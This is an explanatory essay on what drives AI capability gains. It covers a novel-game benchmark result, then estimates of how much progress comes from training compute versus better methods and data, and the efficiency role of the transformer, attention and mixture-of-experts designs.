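A lack of practice could limit models for a long time. People rarely become good at a job without doing it, and most jobs have no large record of what workers tried and what happened next. A model that learned more from each example would still need examples. Simulations can supply them only if the designers already know what counts as success, and a simulated market is of little use if nobody knows what real customers want. If this argument is right, even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for results from the real world.

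People can start new jobs without much relevant experience and learn as they go. A model that could do the same wouldn't need a developer to collect data for the job in advance. Its general ability would be the ability to learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting, which at least one benchmark tries to measure.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that a model enters an environment it has never seen, without instructions. It has to work out the rules, decide what the goal is and reach it. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments.

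GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it a meaningful step change in how efficiently a model learns. But this measure counts only actions, so a model could take few of them and still use a lot of compute thinking before each one.

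The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move. For example, if a model works out on its fifth move that red tiles open doors and the harness deletes that conclusion, the model may have to work it out again on the sixth.

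The standard harness is better for comparing developers, because it runs their models the same way. The higher score is arguably the relevant one for judging what a system can learn, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The 37-point difference shows how much engineering around a model can add. But keeping a model's notes doesn't tell it the rules of a new game, so the harness can't fully explain Astra's success.

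ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of general ability than another high score in mathematics would be, but it is hard to know how unfamiliar the games were. A model that has never seen a particular game may have practised on thousands of similar ones, and Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on. The foundation says the result doesn't prove artificial general intelligence, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules. They also give immediate feedback on every move, which models would seldom get from employers or customers.

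Ordinary work remains harder for models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but the models that fell short included the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is supposed to measure general capability.

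## How much of the gain comes from compute, and how much from better methods and data?

Larger training runs account for roughly half of the recent gains from training language models, and better methods and data account for the rest. The split could be as uneven as 70–30 in either direction. Researchers can estimate compute reasonably well, but they have to infer the contribution of methods and data from the gains that compute doesn't explain.

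### A curve that moves to the left

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains software progress with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows capability. For a given kind of model, capability rises along a curve as training compute increases. Better methods or data shift the whole curve to the left, because each level of capability then requires less compute. Software progress is the size of this shift over a year. If it is threefold, a capability that required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year requires 10²⁵ FLOP this year.

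Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and uses it three times as efficiently, effective compute rises 15-fold. As with spending and cheaper chips, logarithms give each factor's share of the credit:

compute's share = log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) = 59%

If software progress is tenfold a year instead, compute's share falls to 41%. The two contribute equally when software progress is also fivefold.

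Researchers usually measure software progress as a residual. They estimate how much capability should have risen given the growth in compute, then attribute the rest of the gain to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for extra workers and machines. In both cases, any error in measuring the inputs ends up in the residual.

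### The first estimates

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 well-known image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Their estimate depended on using AlexNet as the target. Epoch AI points out that early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes later methods look like a small improvement. A hard target may be out of reach for early methods with almost any amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all of the gain. Changing the target can change the estimated rate of improvement about tenfold.

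In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) avoided choosing a target by fitting a scaling law to about a hundred image-recognition models. They then divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose a model scores 40%, and that more compute alone would raise the score to 60%, better methods alone to 50%, and both together to 80%. Compute adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 25. Methods add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their credit is 15.

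By this method, compute and algorithms each accounted for about 45% of progress in image recognition, and larger datasets accounted for 10%. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that this approach in effect averages over many targets, but that it needs more data than researchers usually have and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

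Ho and others used the same approach for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each training token counts for a fixed percentage more each year. They found that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months), which multiplies it by about 2.7 a year. Many forecasters have since used the rounded figure of threefold a year. A later calculation with updated data gave a wider range, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

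### From threefold to tenfold

For the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from software more cleanly. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation included four models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, so differences within a generation reflected compute alone. They then calculated b for the best models of each period. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so software progress was e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold a year.

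| Models used to estimate k | k | Software progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The estimates vary so much because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If extra compute adds less capability, better software must account for more of the same improvement. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. By their central estimate, capability would have risen about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. It rose 0.55 units a year, so software accounts for just over half of the gain.

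Ho's survey also includes 2025 estimates by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds compute's share of the gain, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 59% |
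| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% |
| Scher's guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 35% |

Ho means his guess to cover all training, including post-training, and he gives his range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. Within that range, compute's share could be from 29% to 70%. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Other summaries of this literature are no closer to agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that estimates still differed by a factor of ten.

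### Why the estimates are so uncertain

To estimate software progress, a researcher needs to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to cover many years. A trend line fitted to the few usable models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would mean software progress of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

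Benchmark scores can also overstate software progress. If developers train models on material that resembles the tests, scores may rise faster than usefulness. Ho makes only a small allowance for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers typically count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like software progress, even though someone had to train the teacher first. Distillation does reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself give the developer of the best model a better one.

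These estimates also largely leave out post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. This is a serious omission because post-training has become much more important since OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a deeper problem in the 2024 language-model study. The study's formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the quality of their software differs and affects how much data or compute they choose to use, the formula can attribute gains to the wrong cause.

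Whitfill simplifies the formula to show how this happens:

ln(error) = constant − β × ln(data) − β_year × year

The rate of software progress is β_year / β, the growth in data that would reduce error as much as a year of better methods does. If developers with good software feel less need for huge datasets, some models trained on little data will do surprisingly well, and data will look less valuable than it is. The estimate of β will then be too low, and the estimated rate of software progress too high. If developers with good software use more data instead, the estimated rate will be too low.

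Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the study overstated the rate of progress ninefold. Correcting for this divides the exponential rate by nine, so threefold a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13-fold, and compute would account for 93% of the gain. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

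Whitfill also simulated the problem with a true rate of 45% a year. The calculation gave 16.5% when data and software quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Nobody knows which correlation is closer to the truth, because there are good reasons to expect either a positive or a negative one. Ho, whose study Whitfill was criticizing, called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

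### Compute at the frontier, methods behind it

The strongest recent evidence for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. They estimated the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

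where y is a model's score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can keep rising as scores approach 100%. The period term covers progress that all developers share, and the developer term covers each company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model.

Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and moving from the first period to the last raised them by 0.69. A developer would have needed 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute, to match this shared progress with compute alone. Developers' own methods also mattered. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after allowing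 for release date.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. Compute explained 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. These figures are the basis for their claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that reached a score of 15%.

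| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Among small models, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with about equal contributions from shared progress and developers' own methods. The fall is 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Methods and data therefore did much more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to create new ones.

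Compute remained the main driver at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues tried finer time periods and other curve shapes, and when they repeated the analysis on a mathematics benchmark, where shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. They left out ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models use while answering. Adding them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale was still the biggest factor.

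### What a comparison of models reveals about growth

Much of the disagreement between the 80–90% figure and estimates that give compute about half the credit comes from the models being compared. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so shared progress of 7.5-fold is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate of threefold. The difference is in compute, which rose about 5,000-fold in the 19 months from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. At the usual fivefold a year, it would have risen about 13-fold.

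Llama 2 was a poor starting point for measuring the frontier because OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The comparison therefore starts with a modest open model and ends with one of the largest models anyone had trained. If compute grew fivefold a year and the estimate of shared progress stayed the same, compute would account for about 56% of the gain.

GPT-4.5's compute is also uncertain. OpenAI hasn't published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. When they removed such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model in the last period. The contribution of compute then fell from 2.9 to 1.5, while the contribution of shared progress stayed at 0.7.

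Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and shared progress explained very little. These shares are a weak guide to how fast methods improve, because they depend on how widely compute and release dates vary in the sample. If every model came out on the same day, release date would explain none of the variation, even if methods were improving tenfold a year. The sample covers only two and a half years, but its models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so differences in compute could affect scores far more than differences in release date could.

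Whitfill's objection applies here too. The developer term treats a company's advantage as constant, but a company's later models usually have better data and methods as well as more compute. The regression may therefore attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better data and methods.

Frontier models up to GPT-4.5 became more capable as training compute grew, but that pattern failed at the next major release, soon after the sample ended. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to the newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet it scored 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. That is about a year's normal progress in six months, and a larger training run can't explain it. GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, so OpenAI may have replaced some training compute with inference compute.

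### Is most "algorithmic progress" better data?

Researchers often call software progress "algorithmic progress". Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, considers this name misleading. He argues that Llama 2 and Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba, have nearly identical designs and training methods, but Qwen3 performs far better because its developers used more data, and data much closer to the tasks people care about. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

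Millidge likens this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human scores on intelligence tests. A child drilled for an exam will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. On this view, some of the measured efficiency gain comes from choosing better training data, and the gain would be smaller on tasks that nobody had prepared the model for.

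Better data is also expensive. Millidge estimates that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI developers that pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. If he is right about the importance of data, developers buy a large part of software progress, which fits the spending explanation.

Millidge admitted that he had little detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran much the same experiment for *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor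 of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined reduction.

Changing both together cut the compute needed by only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate savings can't simply be multiplied, which would give 44-fold. If frontier software had improved 1.57-fold a year while compute grew fivefold a year, compute would account for 78% of the gain.

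But these were tiny models, trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. Small models have little capacity and gain a lot from careful filtering, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design improvements only matter at large scale, where they keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The experiment also left out synthetic data and material written by experts, so it could have understated the contribution of data too.

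The choice of test affected the results too. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and court opinions, scored lower than models trained on an older collection of web pages shared on Reddit. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks were mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have favoured the Pile. "Better data" therefore partly means data that suits the test, as Millidge suspected.

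### What the efficiency figures contain

Three well-known figures seem to show that AI becomes about three or four times as efficient each year. They come from the 2024 language-model study, a guess by Amodei, and the *Price of Progress* analysis of falling prices. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the figures are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. *Price of Progress*, for example, measures the cost of running a model, which falls as developers distil ever better large models into small ones.

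Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, divides the improvements into five kinds:

- Changes to the core learning method. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these have saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts. He considers them important but can't put a number on them.
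- Engineering that makes a particular set of chips run faster. This has a ceiling, because chips can't do more than 100% of the work they are capable of.
- Better data, including distillation and material from paid experts.
- New abilities, such as handling images or reasoning before answering, which he doesn't think a single efficiency figure can describe.

He thinks the 2024 estimate is mostly an artefact, because some older innovations save more compute as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also argues this.

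Byrnes suspects Amodei of counting some improvements twice. Suppose a developer's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The developer buys more, communication between the chips slows them, and useful work falls to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. An engineer could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but outsiders have already counted the extra chips as growth in compute. Figures from a reader of the essay fit this account. Useful work was about 30% of the maximum on a single chip in 2019 and about 40% on 16,000 chips in 2024. Much of the engineering therefore only kept performance from falling.

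Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year in 2025, up from 1.68-fold a year in 2020. Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds unbelievable. That reading seems too harsh, since a steady rise from 1.68-fold to fourfold would give only about 120-fold between 2020 and 2025. Byrnes replies that Amodei also mentioned occasional tenfold improvements, and that three of those alone would give 1,000-fold.

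As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that this drop might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data, though these factors are guesses he chose to fit the total. Of the four, only learning methods and data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they give 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, but both figures describe small models and neither includes the gains from reasoning.

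Another reader objected that reasoning and other post-training can count as efficiency, because they let a small model match a much larger one that lacks them. The same reader questioned whether data and methods are separate at all. AlphaGo Zero trained on games it played against itself, so its algorithm produced its data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems needs both the problems and a method for learning from them.

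## How much depends on the transformer design?

The switch to transformers probably saved developers more compute than all later changes to the design combined. But most of this saving depended on spending, because it grew with the size of training runs. In small experiments, transformers need about an eighth of the compute of the networks they replaced. By extrapolation, they would need less than a thousandth at GPT-3's scale, though nobody has tested this.

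### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. From each vector, an attention layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It then updates each token in three steps:

1. Compare the token's query with the key of every token in view, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A higher total means a closer match.
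2. Turn these totals into weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the values of all the tokens in view, using the weights.

In symbols, the weight that token i gives to token j is

weight = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of e^(qᵢ·kₘ / √d) over every token m in view)

where q is a query, k is a key and d is the length of these vectors. Suppose a model has read "The pump failed because it" and is updating "it". If the exponents are 3 for "pump", 1 for "failed" and 0 for the other three words, the weights are about 78% for "pump", 11% for "failed" and 4% for each of the others. The new vector for "it" therefore contains mostly information about the pump. Nobody programs these matches. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values until the matches help the model predict text.

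*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that attention only computes weighted averages. A transformer therefore follows each attention layer with a feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Large models stack dozens of these pairs. Attention also ignores word order, so developers have to supply each token's position.

### Why transformers train in parallel

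Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each new token. The computer must finish each summary before it can calculate the next, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. According to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), the update formula is nonlinear, which rules out a shortcut that would merge many steps into one.

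Transformers don't have this chain of steps. The whole training text is available from the start, so the computer can update every token in a layer at once and train on every next-token prediction at once. It does this by multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do efficiently. An LSTM layer takes 1,000 sequential steps to process a 1,000-token passage. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, points out that an attention layer takes a fixed number of sequential steps however long the passage is.

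Developers can use many chips to train an LSTM too, by giving each chip different passages. But extra chips can't shorten the 1,000 steps within a passage, and processing more passages at a time brings diminishing returns. A developer with a large cluster can therefore finish a big training run much sooner with a transformer.

Attention also helps with distant words. In an LSTM, information from the first token reaches the thousandth only if it remains through 999 updates of the summary, whereas attention connects the two directly. But attention compares every pair of tokens, so long passages require much more computation. A passage of 1,000 tokens has about a million pairs, and one of 100,000 has about ten billion. Transformers also lose much of their speed advantage when generating text, because they generate one token at a time.

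### Small gains in small experiments

The 2024 study of language models that estimated a threefold yearly gain from better methods implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, presented at ICML 2026).

The first experiments were ablations, which reverse one feature of a model at a time to see how much worse it gets. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The table shows how much less compute it needed with each modern feature.

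| Feature | Older version | Modern version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87-fold |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Function in the feed-forward layers | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05-fold |

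Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are.

The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach's team built a "retro" transformer with the older version of everything in the table except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one on the fitted curves, or 2.7 times on individual training runs. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original car. Tests of single parts therefore exaggerate how much each part contributes.

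The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in the first version of the paper and 7.9 times as efficient in the revision. The team estimated from other studies that inventions it hadn't tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. The combined gain is less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing gains might appear only in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same kind of web text. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was 6.3-fold when it used 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold when it used 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised figures are 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

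Compute rose 30-fold between these two points, while the advantage rose 4.1-fold, or 3.7-fold in the revision. That works out to a 2.6-fold increase in the advantage for each tenfold increase in compute, or 2.4-fold on the revised figures.

This growth comes from the difference between the fitted scaling exponents. Reducible error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times the compute removed 19% of a transformer's reducible error but only 14% of an LSTM's. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times its own previous compute. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute needed to keep pace therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

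Applying the two growth rates from 10¹⁵ FLOP upwards gives the following multiples:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute an LSTM needs, first version | Extra compute an LSTM needs, revised |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 43-fold | 46-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 300-fold | 270-fold |
| 10²¹ | 2,000-fold | 1,500-fold |
| 10²³ | 14,000-fold | 9,000-fold |

These figures count arithmetic operations, not time, so they leave out the transformer's additional advantage of being able to use many chips at once.

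### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach's team first estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold by 2025, including the gain from mixture-of-experts models, a later modification of the transformer. They attributed a factor of 846 to the move from LSTMs to transformers scaled by the Kaplan team's method, nearly 10 to the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data, and about 2.5 to everything else. The first two factors account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

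The conference summary of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a 6,930-fold gain up to 2023, with close to 90% of it from scale-dependent innovations, meaning methods whose efficiency gain grows with compute. The revision lowers the total to 3,360-fold but leaves the share almost unchanged at 88%. The new total is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain the theory was supposed to account for, so more of that gain is now left for better data and other improvements to explain.

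The benefit of the Chinchilla rebalancing grows with scale for a different reason. Kaplan's rule, which favoured larger models over more data, worked well at the sizes his team tested, but it left models increasingly short of data as compute budgets grew. According to the paper's formula, a developer who followed the rule would have wasted less than a quarter of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but would have used 3.4 times as much as necessary at 10²² and about seven times as much at 10²³.

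The 846-fold and tenfold gains are not independent measurements. Gundlach's team trained every model in the scaling experiments on an amount of data proportional to its size. They therefore measured the advantage of well-balanced transformers over LSTMs, then calculated how much of that advantage developers would have lost by following Kaplan's rule.

### How growing budgets can look like new inventions

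On the revised figures in the table above, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM rises sixfold between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP. If researchers had stopped improving the transformer years ago while developers kept buying more compute, comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would still have shown a sixfold gain in efficiency over that range.

The result can therefore depend on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't rise compared with ordinary transformers if mixture-of-experts models are assumed to save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

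Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's first figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the gain would still have come from the switch away from LSTMs.

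This makes it harder to divide the credit between compute and methods. Without the transformer, extra compute would have achieved much less. But if Gundlach's team is right, some of what researchers measured as steady improvement in methods was the transformer becoming more valuable as developers spent more. That favours the spending explanation over the idea that methods improve at a constant rate regardless of budget.

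### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The most serious weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. In its survey of software progress, Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the results extend to 10²³. Even the 26-fold figure appears to rely on a fitted curve, because an LSTM with that disadvantage would have needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, well beyond the largest LSTM run.

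Small errors in the slopes grow large when extrapolated this far. The estimate depends on the gap between the two exponents, which is only 0.026. When Gundlach's team made the gap 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two main changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

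The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. Their training procedure corrected the LSTM over stretches of only 32 tokens, which may have limited what it learned from earlier text. However, no passage was longer than 128 tokens, so transformers had little chance to benefit from their direct links between distant words.

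The experiments also couldn't detect gains from better data, because the researchers trained all the models on the same web text and scored them by their prediction error on such text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found a tenfold gain for its best dataset, though most common web datasets were within threefold of one another. They also left out post-training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

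Both omissions make it harder to apply the result to recent progress, though neither affects the comparison with LSTMs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Innovations that help only in larger runs can't explain that improvement. Better data is a more plausible explanation.

### What has changed since 2017?

The core of the transformer design has changed little. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, and finds that the two don't look very different. His best guess is that software progress is tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. He finds it hard to attribute a gain that large to the differences in design.

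The scaling experiments support him. Reducible error fell with the 0.089 power of compute for the retro transformer and the 0.093 power for the modern one. If the trends in these experiments continued to 10²³ FLOP, a 2017-style transformer would need only about three times as much compute as a modern one, while an LSTM would need thousands of times as much. Patel and Han found a similarly small gain of 3.7-fold from newer recipes, although they trained with more compute than Gundlach's team.

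Mixture of experts is the main exception. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in each feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without more computation per token. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token, and it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

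Gundlach's team didn't test mixture of experts, but assumed from earlier studies that it at most doubles efficiency, regardless of scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group found a larger gain that grows with compute. They trained more than 300 models and predicted that, at 10²² FLOP, a model using about 3% of its experts for each token would be over seven times as efficient as a dense one.

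To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower error and did slightly better on benchmarks, with less than a seventh of the compute. Its training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than Gundlach's largest LSTM, so this test is much more direct evidence about large models, though the company was testing a design for its own products.

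Forethought also cites a study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the exact gain from mixture of experts is uncertain. Using a sevenfold gain instead of a twofold one in Gundlach's original calculation raises the total from 21,400-fold to about 75,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing then account for 81% of the total instead of 91%, or 98% when combined with mixture of experts. The correction therefore strengthens the claim that gains depend on scale, but weakens the claim that the design has hardly improved since 2017.

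Attention has changed too, mostly to save memory. While a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory in a long conversation. In Meta's Llama 3, groups of attention heads share keys and values, while DeepSeek compressed them into smaller vectors. These changes make a model cheaper to run but barely show up in a comparison of training compute.

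*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up, followed by bolder changes such as the new optimizer Muon and DeepSeek's version of attention. Even small changes can be essential to a large training run. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han suggest that improvements to models mattered more for making larger runs possible than for increasing efficiency.

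"The same design" is therefore a fair description of how information moves between tokens and how steeply a dense transformer's error falls with compute. It is a less fair description of models that use a few percent of their experts for each token, and it leaves out the engineering that allowed developers to use so much compute.

### Could another design have done as well?

The same spending on 2017-era LSTMs probably wouldn't have produced the recent gains. If the revised slopes hold, an LSTM trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would match a transformer trained with about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-2. The LSTM would also have taken far longer to train on the same cluster. Even if the true gap is much smaller, the same money would have bought a much weaker model.

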